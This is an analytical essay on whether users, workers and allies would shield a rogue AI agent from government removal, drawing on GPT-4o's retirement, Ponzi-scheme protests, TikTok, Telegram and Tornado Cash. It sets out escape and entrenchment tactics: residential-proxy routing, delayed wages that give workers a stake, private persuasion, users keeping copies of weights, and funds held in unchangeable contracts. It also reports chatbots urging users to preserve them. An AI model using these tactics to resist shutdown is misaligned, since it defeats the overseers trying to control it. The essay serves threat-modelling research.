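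These incentives suggest that few bandwidth sharers or mules would openly defend a network, though a public campaign by either group would count against this prediction. They could still make a rogue agent harder to contain without saying anything. If the agent sent its traffic through 100,000 homes, it could keep using each connection until the householder removed the app or somebody blocked that connection.

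### Would people work for an AI?

RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people for errands, opened in February 2026. It is a lawful business run by its founders, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani. The tasks include checking that a shop exists, holding up a sign for a photograph and watering a tree, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. The agents usually act for a company or a developer, so they are not rogue, but the site gives some idea of how many people would accept an AI as an employer.

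| Date in 2026 | People signed up, according to the site | Work available or completed |
|---|---|---|
| February | 539,000 | 303 public job posts with places for 12,049 workers |
| March | More than 590,000 | About 11,300 jobs on offer and 5,500 completed |
| July | More than 776,000 | No comparable count |

The February figures come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), for which Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public job post on one day. The posts had attracted 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25. Requesters had marked 37 posts as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. One of the researchers responded to a post by following an Instagram page and sending in a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

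The March figures appear in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026), which attributes the count of completed jobs to Tani. Even if a different person did each job, fewer than one in a hundred of those registered had completed one. Reece Rogers, a Wired journalist, lowered his rate to $5 an hour and still heard nothing from the agents. He "didn't make a single cent", according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

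Signing up is also easy, and not everyone who joins is looking for work. A lawyer from Iran who wrote about the site for JURIST joined mostly out of curiosity and found that it offered no jobs in Iran. Applicants also may not know whether a person or software posted a job. Mehta and Deshkumar found that about a third of the posts came through channels meant for software. The site labelled all of these posters "human", and a person could have been behind any of the posts.

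An AI employer would probably have little trouble finding applicants, but those applicants would have little reason to defend it. Most people on RentAHuman seem never to have earned anything there, and a typical job is a one-off that pays $25. Someone who found regular work with an agent might have more reason to defend it, because they would have to compete with many other people for another job.

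### What turns a payee into a defender?

Many investors in both MMM and DMG had put in sums they could not easily replace, were still waiting for their money, could discuss their investment openly, and believed that the government had caused the loss. Because these conditions occurred together, we cannot tell from these cases how much each one mattered. Both schemes are also famous partly because of the protests. DMG was one of more than 200 schemes operating in Colombia in 2008, and customers of the others may have behaved differently.

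The clearest evidence comes from investors who were still owed money. MMM's investors supported Mavrodi while he promised to pay and turned on him when he refused, although the amount he owed them had not changed. They seem to have been defending their chance of repayment more than Mavrodi himself. Sude's founder gave up the protection that such hopes provide when she admitted that the money was gone.

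A rogue AI could build the same kind of support just by paying late. If it owed 50,000 workers $400 each, removing it would put $20 million of wages at risk. Workers would have a reason to keep the agent running until the next payday, and by then it would owe them for another month. They would have much less reason to defend an agent that paid at the end of each task.

A large stake makes protest more worthwhile, but it does not fully explain the crowd in Bogotá. On Olson's account, each investor should have stayed at home and let others demand that DMG be reopened. Murcia's call to protest, the company of other investors and anger at Uribe probably helped bring them out.

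Unlike darknet buyers, DMG's customers could protest without confessing to a crime. The company had shops, branded shirts and cards that people carried in their wallets, and investors could queue at a stadium to register their claims. A rogue AI's workers could be this open only while they believed their employer was legitimate, or while helping it was still legal.

Whether people blame the state depends partly on when it acts. If officials close a scheme while it is still paying, they interrupt a business that has so far kept its promises. If they wait for it to default, its customers can see that it has failed, but more of them will have lost money. Colombia's regulators had tried to stop DMG 14 months before the final closure, and their failure let the company take more deposits and claim that it had beaten the government in a legal dispute. Officials who waited for a rogue AI's customers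 to lose faith in it would also give it time to copy itself.

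## What do people do when an AI they rely on is withdrawn?

Investors in MMM and DMG protested because they were owed money. Users of GPT-4o, one of the AI models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, had no savings at stake, but when they lost the model in August 2025, they complained loudly enough to get it back within days. OpenAI retired it permanently six months later and did not reverse the decision when users complained again.

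### August 2025: OpenAI backs down

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and some paying users liked its warm conversational style (TechBriefly, *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month*, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts without warning. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, losing a particular model broke the work routines some users had built around it. Others felt they had lost somebody. One user's post about how GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes.

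On Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return. He called its sudden removal a mistake and later promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. Only paying subscribers got the model back (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

Some people were similarly attached to another company's models. Five days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, a family of models made by the AI company Anthropic.

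### February 2026: OpenAI goes ahead

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered much of what people had liked about it. Gizmochina reported that more than 22,000 people signed a petition against the decision and a few subscribers cancelled. OpenAI retired the model on the planned date.

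The campaign was better organised than it had been in August. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) set OpenAI a deadline, threatened a mass cancellation and asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate. Three months after the retirement, the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking OpenAI to bring the model back, if necessary for an extra fee, and said the company had never replied.

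The two sides disagree about what it means that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users used GPT-4o daily. The #keep4o movement estimates that ChatGPT has about 800 million users, so 0.1% would be about 800,000 people. It objects that most of the 800 million used the free version and could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 800,000 would be 2% of the people who could choose it. The petition's 22,000 signatures, however, would equal less than 3% of GPT-4o's daily users.

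| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, on its first day | GPT-5.2, after OpenAI had worked on the newer models' warmth and tone |
| Who lost access | Most users at once | Individual subscribers first |
| Result | Paying subscribers got GPT-4o back | OpenAI went ahead |

By February, most people who could accept a substitute had probably switched. Many who stayed with GPT-4o presumably found that the newer models did not work as well for them. Those who stayed had more reason to protest than the average user did in August, but OpenAI had fewer customers to lose.

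OpenAI also withdrew the model in stages. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), and developers could still pay to use it in their own software for the time being. The customers most likely to have lawyers and large budgets therefore had less reason to join the February campaign.

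Keeping the model may also have become riskier. At least eight lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o worsened users' mental health crises. OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement, so it is unclear whether they affected the decision. Because all these conditions changed between August and February, we cannot tell from these two episodes which change mattered most.

### What were the protesters angry about?

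The most detailed study of the August protest is *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them.

Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% showed practical dependence, such as using it for creative work. These figures include the 6% that showed both. Most of the posts showed neither, so the protest was not all grief for a lost friend.

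Lai also asked whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice protested differently. She used software to search for phrases about losing a choice and graded each post from 0 to 3. She also used it to search for rights-based protest, using words such as "rights", "consent" and "democracy", and relational protest, using words such as "grief", "friend" and "betrayal".

| Wording about the loss of choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
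|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied (grades 0 and 1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit, such as "no option" (grade 2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" (grade 3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The 51.6% figure represents 16 of 31 posts. If those posts were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 35% and 68%. The uncertainty is larger than that because some accounts posted many times and their posts are not independent.

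The study is also observational, so it cannot show that feeling forced made people demand rights. Someone who was already angry about companies' power might have used both kinds of language. The two lists of phrases are also close in meaning. Lai's examples include "removed without consent" as coercive wording and "consent" as a sign of rights-based protest. The software missed about nine in ten of the posts in which human readers saw some loss of choice, so many of these ended up in the comparison group. Lai treats the jump at grade 3 as suggestive, but the #keep4o movement's press release cites it as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable".

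If the link is real, it matters for removing a rogue AI service, because users would always experience the removal as forced on them. People who might otherwise have mourned in private could start arguing about consent and fair treatment. Those arguments may win support from people who never used the service, much as the Pirate Party gained from anger about surveillance.

The GPT-4o case fits the earlier prediction that people attached to an AI companion would protest publicly, even if only in small numbers. But Lai studied only people who used the protest hashtag. Many others may have been fond of GPT-4o but switched to GPT-5 without posting anything, which would count against the prediction.

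### Could users take their companion elsewhere?

Lai explains the protest partly through Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Many posters believed that their companion could exist only inside GPT-4o. One of them, who called the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A user who believes this gains nothing by moving to another company's chatbot, and can get the companion back only by making OpenAI reverse its decision.

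The argument is plausible, though the evidence for it is incomplete. Lai found few posts about moving to a rival, but people who had moved and were content had little reason to post under #keep4o.

Lai cites two earlier cases from other researchers' work that help fill that gap. One involved Soulmate, an app for creating AI companions. According to a study by Jaime Banks, when the app shut down, its users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some thought of their companion as an idea or a set of data and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others thought it belonged only to Soulmate and grieved its loss.

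Replika, another companion app, stayed open but removed erotic role-play in 2023. A study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues found that users felt betrayed and experienced the change as the death of their companion. They could direct their anger at a company still in business, which later restored the feature for existing users. Soulmate's users had less to gain from protest once the whole service was closing. People seem more likely to campaign when someone can still reverse the decision. After an eradication order, that person would usually be a minister or a judge.

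#### What changes when somebody has a copy?

People can move an AI companion in two ways. They can save its name, history and manner of speaking and paste these into a different model, which is easy but produces an imitation. They can also copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the original on another computer.

Only the original weights could give people attached to GPT-4o the same model again. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports an OpenAI developer's explanation that random factors change a model's personality with every training run. OpenAI therefore could not have recreated GPT-4o's character by retraining it. The company had never released the weights, so no user could keep a copy, and the campaign demanded that it publish a text-only version of them.

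If users of a rogue AI could obtain its weights, fewer of them would need to protest its removal, because they could keep running it themselves. Removal would then meet less political opposition, but eradication would be harder. Suppose an agent had 800,000 devoted users and one in 10,000 saved a working copy. Those 80 people would not complain to officials, who would have 80 more copies to find. One person with a copy of GPT-4o could have kept it running after its retirement, which supporters failed to reverse with 22,000 signatures.

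Lai suggests that AI companies could soften such losses by keeping archives, offering optional access to old models or letting users carry part of a relationship to a new model. The first two would defeat the purpose of withdrawing a dangerous model. The third might still work, because companies could give a safer model the user's saved conversations without reusing the old weights.

### When a government does the withdrawing

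GPT-4o, Replika and Soulmate were lawful products withdrawn or changed by the companies that owned them. None of them was a dangerous agent that a state was trying to remove. This limits what they can tell us about rogue AI in several ways:

- OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen in August, since unhappy subscribers could stop paying. A government that removed a rogue AI would lose no subscriptions, though it might lose votes.
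- GPT-4o's users could protest under their own names because using it was legal. Customers of a rogue AI might be admitting to an offence.
- The dispute was mainly between a company and its customers. If a rogue AI threatened a payment system or a hospital, people who had never used it would have reason to demand its removal.
- OpenAI still had GPT-4o after withdrawing it, so it could give way on Sunday to complaints that began on Thursday. Once officials had destroyed every copy of a rogue AI, there would be nothing to give back.

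The first three differences suggest that users would cause a government less trouble than the GPT-4o case implies. The fourth favours quick eradication, but if officials had to hunt for copies over many months, the agent's users would have time to organise.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban later that month after OpenAI responded to them. ChatGPT was only four months old, but some Italian programmers complained online that it had become an essential part of their working day.

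Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tested whether the ban had hurt programmers' work. They used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italians with people in nearby countries before and after the ban. The neighbours' records indicate what would probably have happened in Italy without it.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT briefly reduced some software developers' output, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day was normally about 2.4%. In Italy it fell by roughly half over the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear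 change, and neither did the work of users who listed no organisation.

The economists thought programmers had lost time finding ways around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and then fell back. Use of Tor bridges, which help people reach the Tor network where it is blocked, was about 9% higher over the week.

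*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later version of the study, replaced these results. It tracked over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant fall in overall output. Italians did close fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. But less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code at the time, and beginners may have spent more time correcting them than they saved by using it. It may also have distracted them.

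The evidence for a brief fall in output is therefore weak, while the sudden interest in workarounds appears in both versions. People may overestimate how much they need an AI tool, but they can still complain about losing it and look for ways to keep it.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was also a mild test of dependence. It began just before Easter, workarounds were easy, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. A company that has since handed whole tasks to AI agents could lose much more. The ban also blocked access to ChatGPT without shutting down its servers. If one country blocked a rogue AI's website, people would evade the block in similar ways, but they could not use a virtual private network to reach an agent that no longer runs anywhere.

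### Could an AI recruit its own defenders?

GPT-4o's users organised themselves, and OpenAI could control what the model told them about its retirement. The #keep4o movement alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to describe the change as positive and safe. Nobody could give a rogue AI that instruction. Such an AI could ask every user for help in a private conversation, using what it knew about them. That appeal would be more personal than the protest button in Uber's app.

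Such an appeal could be effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

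The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and were paid to prepare. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI raised it by about 13. Across the attitude experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

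The AI seems to have won by supplying more information more quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, it only matched debaters who had practised against it. In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

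These experiments did not test whether an AI could persuade people to protect it. Agreeing with a policy or giving to a well-known charity is easy and carries no legal risk. Users might also distrust an AI pleading for its own survival, and officials could use AI to argue the other side.

Persuading people would not be enough. If a rogue AI had 2 million users and got 1% of them to sign a petition, it would collect 20,000 signatures, slightly fewer than GPT-4o's supporters did. It might gain more from finding a few people willing to pay for a server or store a copy of it.

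*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes the nearest example of chatbots gaining advocates. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and described a pattern that became common in April 2025, mostly among ChatGPT users. A user would announce that a distinct personality had "awakened" in the chatbot, then post manifestos the chatbot had written and set up online communities for similar personalities. Some campaigned for AI rights. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the right they cared about most was a form of memory and continuity.

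Some users also made what they called "spores", files describing a personality in enough detail to revive it later or in another model. Lopez reports that the chatbot often suggested this itself. A spore does not contain the model's weights, so it cannot restore a deleted AI. But people willing to write and share these files might also agree to look after a copy of the weights.

Lopez's account shows that this behaviour exists, but it is weak evidence of how common it is. She searched for striking cases rather than drawing a random sample, so we cannot tell what share of ChatGPT's users behaved this way. It is also hard to tell from public posts who started each project. A user who wanted an awakened companion could have steered the chatbot towards that role, and about half of the prompts Lopez tried for summoning such personalities worked. The personalities ran on companies' servers, so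 they were not rogue agents.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez compares the chatbots to parasites because most of the cases seemed to harm the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. One reader replied with a simpler explanation. Users who believe the personality is conscious and in danger may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid. The reader thought such help was probably misguided, but closer to altruism than to infection.

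The two explanations lead to different expectations about a rogue AI. A customer who wants cheap translations may leave after learning that nobody controls the AI. Someone who believes the AI is a person could take the same news as a reason to help it, since it has no company to protect it. Offering a cheaper or better model, or compensation, would not address that concern.

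## When have users made governments back down?

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days because it owned the model and wanted to keep its subscribers. A government that backs down over a popular service usually has to repeal a rule, stop enforcing one or lose in court. At least one of these happened in each of the five cases below, but the part users played varied widely.

These cases are famous because officials gave way, so they cannot show how often users win. India banned the video app TikTok in June 2020, when it had roughly 200 million users there, and kept the ban for years. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, formerly Twitter, in August 2024 and lifted the block in October, after X obeyed the court's orders and paid its fines.

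### Uber in New York (2015)

In 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a limit on new ride-hailing cars that would have held the growth of services such as Uber to 1% for a year while the city studied traffic congestion, according to DNAinfo (2015).

Uber added a "De Blasio" option to its app, which showed customers a map without cars and warned that the proposed cap would make this real. It also ran television commercials claiming the cap would destroy 10,000 jobs, as Engadget's *New York City halts its plan to slow down Uber* (2015) describes. Others accused the mayor of serving the yellow taxi industry, one of his biggest donors. Governor Andrew Cuomo and a growing number of other officials asked the city council to delay its vote, according to WNYC's *Uber and City Broker an 11th Hour Deal*.

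On 21 July the council's speaker, Melissa Mark-Viverito, telephoned de Blasio in Rome. An unnamed city official told the Associated Press (2015) that she told him she had enough votes to pass the cap but was losing support and wanted another option. The next day, on the eve of the vote, the city dropped the cap and settled for a four-month traffic study, for which Uber agreed to provide trip data. Officials said they might still impose a cap later, according to The Daily Beast (2015).

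Uber's customers probably helped, since the speaker was losing votes during the campaign. But the governor, several celebrities and expensive advertising also put pressure on the council, and we cannot tell how many members changed their minds because of their constituents.

The city did impose a cap three years later, in August 2018, when the council froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year. Uber campaigned against this too. But by then New York had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015, and several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. The harm was easier to see, and taxi drivers had organised to demand a limit. Uber's customers had won a three-year delay. A delay that long would help a rogue AI agent far more, because it could use the time to copy itself.

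### TikTok in the United States (2024 to 2026)

TikTok tried a similar method on Congress. On 5 March 2024, members of both parties introduced a bill that would require TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app within 165 days or have it shut out of the United States. The sponsors feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched.

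Two days later, many users opened TikTok to a message urging them to "speak up now" before their government took away the free expression of 170 million Americans. The message had a button for calling Congress. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* reports that a journalist could dismiss the message only by pressing the button or resetting the app, though TikTok said users could close it.

The calls overwhelmed congressional offices. Aides told Semafor that some offices had received as many as 50, and one caller threatened suicide. Fortune (2024) reported that other offices switched off their phones. It does not take many people to overwhelm an office. Even if all 435 House offices had received 50 calls each, the callers would have been about one in 7,800 of TikTok's American users.

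That same afternoon, a House committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) treats the unusual margin as a sign of the members' anger. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the campaign had only exposed TikTok's power over its users, and some staff dismissed the callers as pranksters or people who spent all day on the app, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*.

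The calls may therefore have hardened some votes. But the bill had strong support in both parties before the calls began, and nobody knows how the committee would have voted without them. Six days later, the full House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65. NTD's *TikTok Urges Users to Call Congress After House Passes Bill* (2024) reports that TikTok then prompted its users to call their senators. The Senate passed a version that allowed 270 days for a sale, and President Joe Biden signed it on 24 April.

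De Blasio was worried about traffic, and Uber's messages to its customers gave him no new evidence for that concern. TikTok's message, however, seemed to demonstrate what Congress feared, that a foreign company could influence millions of Americans. A rogue AI that asked its users to lobby for it would be closer to TikTok's position, because the request would give new evidence to officials who already feared that it could manipulate people.

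Public support for a TikTok ban did fall. Polls by the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults favoured one in March 2023, 38% that autumn, 32% in summer 2024 and 34% in early 2025. Most of the decline came before TikTok's first prompt, so the prompts cannot explain it. Congress also passed the law after much of the decline had happened.

TikTok challenged the law in court, as did a group of its video creators, whose legal fees it paid. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline for a sale. TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day, then returned after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law immediately. On 20 January he ordered a delay of 75 days, which he extended several times.

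Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but in 2024 he campaigned on saving it, and he later credited it with helping him win young voters. One of his major potential donors, Jeff Yass, had an investment firm that owned about 15% of ByteDance, though Trump said they did not discuss TikTok when they met in March 2024. Users' phone calls had failed to stop Congress from passing the law, but their votes, or Trump's belief that he had won them, may have helped persuade him not to enforce it.

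In January 2026, a new company with mostly American and other non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Users kept the app, and Congress got much of the ownership change it wanted, about a year late. The compromise was possible because TikTok had an owner who could sell it.

### Telegram in Russia (2018 to 2020, and since 2025)

Russian users of Telegram had far less hope of persuading their politicians, but most of them kept using the app. Russia's security service, the FSB, wanted Telegram's encryption keys so that it could read private messages. It demanded access after investigators accused two suspects in the 2017 St Petersburg metro bombing of planning the attack over the app, according to The Moscow Times (2020). Telegram said it had no access to users' keys. On 13 April 2018, a Moscow court ordered the app blocked.

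Telegram then moved its traffic to internet addresses owned by Amazon and Google. Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked those addresses in bulk. This also took down the sites of many unrelated businesses that rented computers from the two companies, as TASS's *Russian media watchdog unblocks 2.7 mln IP addresses belonging to Amazon* describes. Customers lost access to some banking and shopping sites, while Telegram suffered only occasional outages.

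Thousands of people demonstrated in Moscow on 30 April, many of them throwing paper planes, Telegram's symbol. The block stayed in force for two more years. Over that time, Telegram's Russian audience grew from about 15 million to 30 million, according to Riddle (2020). Government agencies and state media also kept using it, openly breaking the government's own ban.

Roskomnadzor lifted the block on 18 June 2020 and praised Telegram founder Pavel Durov's readiness to fight terrorism and extremism. Two weeks earlier, Durov had asked the government to let his 30 million Russian users "use the service more comfortably" (Meduza, 2020). Freedom House's *Russia* (2020) described the decision as conditional on Telegram's cooperation, including its willingness to hand over personal information.

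Users made the block look futile by evading it, but the technical failure, the damage to other businesses and Durov's offer all gave the government reasons to end it. The regulator could also present its defeat as an agreement. Much of Telegram's protection came from companies that only wanted their own sites back.

The government later tried again, restricting calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025 and starting to slow all of Telegram on 10 February 2026. Critics included supporters of the war in Ukraine. One military blogger said the regulator was helping the enemy and would leave Russian troops to rely on carrier pigeons, according to *Russia is restricting access to Telegram* (Kottasová, Saltman and colleagues, 2026).

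This time there was a substitute, MAX, a messaging app made by a company close to the state. The government requires phone sellers to install it, and schools and universities have had to move their communications there. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) gives MAX 77.5 million monthly users in February 2026, against 95.7 million for Telegram. Telegram had lost only 280,000 users since January, while WhatsApp had lost 9 million.

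Many businesses still expected their customers to be on Telegram. Advertisers increased their spending there while they waited to see whether officials would fine them for it, according to CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026). But the regulator had learned to restrict individual connections without blocking everybody else on the same infrastructure. By late November, proxies, the relay servers that people use to get around the block, lasted only minutes (Antipov, *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок*, 2026).

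The 2018 block on Telegram gave banks and shops reason to complain if it took down their websites. More precise filtering removes that reason, even if the app is just as popular. Similarly, a government that could remove only a rogue AI's own accounts and servers would face fewer complaints than one that had to cut off a whole cloud provider.

### Nepal (September 2025)

Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X, on 4 September 2025. The platforms had failed to register under new rules, according to Torre News' *Nepal lifts social media ban after 19 die in street protests* (2025), and local media said the rules censored free speech. Millions of Nepalis work abroad and use such platforms to talk to their families.

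On 8 September young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Some broke through barriers, and police opened fire. At least 19 people died and more than 400 were injured, according to JURIST's *Gen Z protests in Nepal result in 19 deaths, prime minister resignation* (2025). The government lifted the ban early the next morning. Protesters then set fire to the homes of political leaders, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned that day. The death toll later passed 70.

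This was by far the fastest reversal of the five, but the ban alone may not explain the government's fall, because the protesters were also angry about corruption. Before the ban, young Nepalis had been sharing videos that contrasted the luxurious lives of politicians' children with their own. The protesters treated the ban as a symbol of corruption and bad government, according to Business Today's *Nepal Withdraws Social Media Ban After Deadly Youth Protests* (2025).

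The order of events supports this wider explanation. The protests continued and grew more violent after the government restored Facebook and YouTube (Ford, 2025, *Nepal PM resigns as anti-corruption protests escalate*). If people had mainly wanted the sites back, most could have gone home on Tuesday morning. Tens of thousands stayed on the streets even after Oli resigned (Associated Press, 2025, *Nepal's prime minister resigns as protests against the government and corruption rage*). By then they were also reacting to the police killings.

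Nepal's earlier ban on TikTok, which is roughly comparable, did not bring down the government. It began in November 2023 and ended nine months later, after the company agreed to cooperate. It covered a single app, so people had other ways to talk to one another, whereas the 2025 ban blocked most of those at once.

The communications minister, Prithvi Subba Gurung, said the government did not regret the ban and had lifted it because protesters were using it as a "pretext", according to The Record's *Nepal lifts social media ban after deadly youth protests* (2025). He had an obvious interest in playing down his own decision. The ban probably determined when the protests broke out and how many people joined, but corruption and the shootings better explain why the government fell.

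### Tornado Cash (2022 to 2025)

The six people who went to court over the Tornado Cash sanctions achieved more than the thousands who called Congress to support TikTok. Tornado Cash is also the closest legal parallel to a rogue AI service, because no person or company could change or stop its core software.

The software is a mixer, which hides where cryptocurrency comes from. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool on the public Ethereum network and later withdraws the same amount to a different account. An observer can easily match the deposit to the withdrawal if only one person uses the pool, but if a thousand people deposit the same amount, any of them could own the money that comes out. Each deposit, whether from an honest user or a criminal, therefore makes the others harder to trace.

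The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use its pools. According to WorldECR (2025), the Treasury said the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, and Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, paid for their case. Coinbase stood to lose far more than the users did if the Treasury could sanction software, so it was the kind of large beneficiary Olson expected to act.

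The plaintiffs were also sympathetic. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift. Another began using it after somebody linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. They lost in the lower court, then won on appeal in the federal Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024.

#### Why the court would not call it property

The court's decision depended on the meaning of "property". US law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Willett (2024) wrote for three judges that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others from it.

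In a 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, Tornado Cash's developers permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete at least 20 small programs ("smart contracts"), including the pools. After that, nobody could keep anyone else out of the pools, so the judges held that the programs were not property.

The Treasury also argued that its own rules counted contracts and services as property. The court found that the programs were neither. A contract needs two parties, and here a user dealt only with software. The programs had no owner who could unplug them, unlike the vending machine to which the lower court had compared them. A service requires human effort, and the judges considered the programs a tool for providing one.

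The judges admitted that putting some uncontrollable technology beyond sanctions had real disadvantages, but said that only Congress could change the law. They also noted that the sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from using the pools. People who obeyed the law, however, had to stay away or seek a licence to recover their money.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, two years and seven months after adding it. It cited a review of "novel legal and policy issues", according to the law firm Steptoe. The court's ruling covered only programs that nobody could change, but the Treasury went further and lifted sanctions on the website too, as DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes. The Trump administration's friendlier attitude to cryptocurrency may explain this extra concession, but not the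 ruling, which came two months before Trump took office.

The Treasury argued that the case was over because delisting Tornado Cash had given the users everything they wanted. The users pressed for a judgment anyway, according to the law firm Paul Hastings, and in April 2025 the lower court barred the Treasury from reimposing the sanctions.

#### The developer's trial

Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, still faced prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but deadlocked on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Prosecutors asked to retry him on those charges in October 2026, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

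Storm argued that maintaining a lawful tool does not make him responsible for the criminals who use it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped money launderers and profited from them. At a hearing in April 2026, one prosecutor seemed to imply that people whose funds were mixed with criminals' money might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. The judge did not decide at the hearing whether to acquit him. Removing sanctions from a service does not protect its developers from prosecution, and even a vague threat of liability could make its users reluctant to defend it.

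#### Would the same argument protect an AI?

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would cover only parts of a rogue AI service. An AI model has to run on computers that somebody owns, and a hosting company can switch them off or wipe them, so the model is more like the vending machine than the Tornado Cash pools. But if the agent kept customers' money in programs that nobody could change, those programs might keep working after investigators had wiped every copy of the agent. Customers who could still withdraw their deposits would have less to protest about.

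A missing owner could also complicate sanctions against the agent's own bank account. The Treasury would need to show that a foreign country or person had an interest in the money, and the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash could count as such a person. Officials could still try other options, such as a court order against the hosting company. The ruling also interprets one American law and binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But an agent that needed to keep paying for servers would benefit from 31 months of doubt about a government's powers.

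### Which conditions mattered?

| Condition | Uber | TikTok | Telegram, 2018–20 | Nepal's platforms | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful to use before the state acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wealthy backer | Uber | ByteDance and its investors | Durov | None prominent | Coinbase |
| Organisation | App messages and advertising | App messages and a lawsuit | Mostly individual evasion | Youth protests | A lawsuit by six users |
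| Visible harm from the service | Congestion, with its cause disputed | Mostly feared | Alleged use by terrorists | Little | Large-scale money laundering |
| Available substitute | Taxis | Other video apps | Other messaging apps | Few, because the ban was so broad | Other mixers |
| Ally in power | Governor Cuomo | Trump | Officials who used it | None prominent | Trump's administration, after the ruling |
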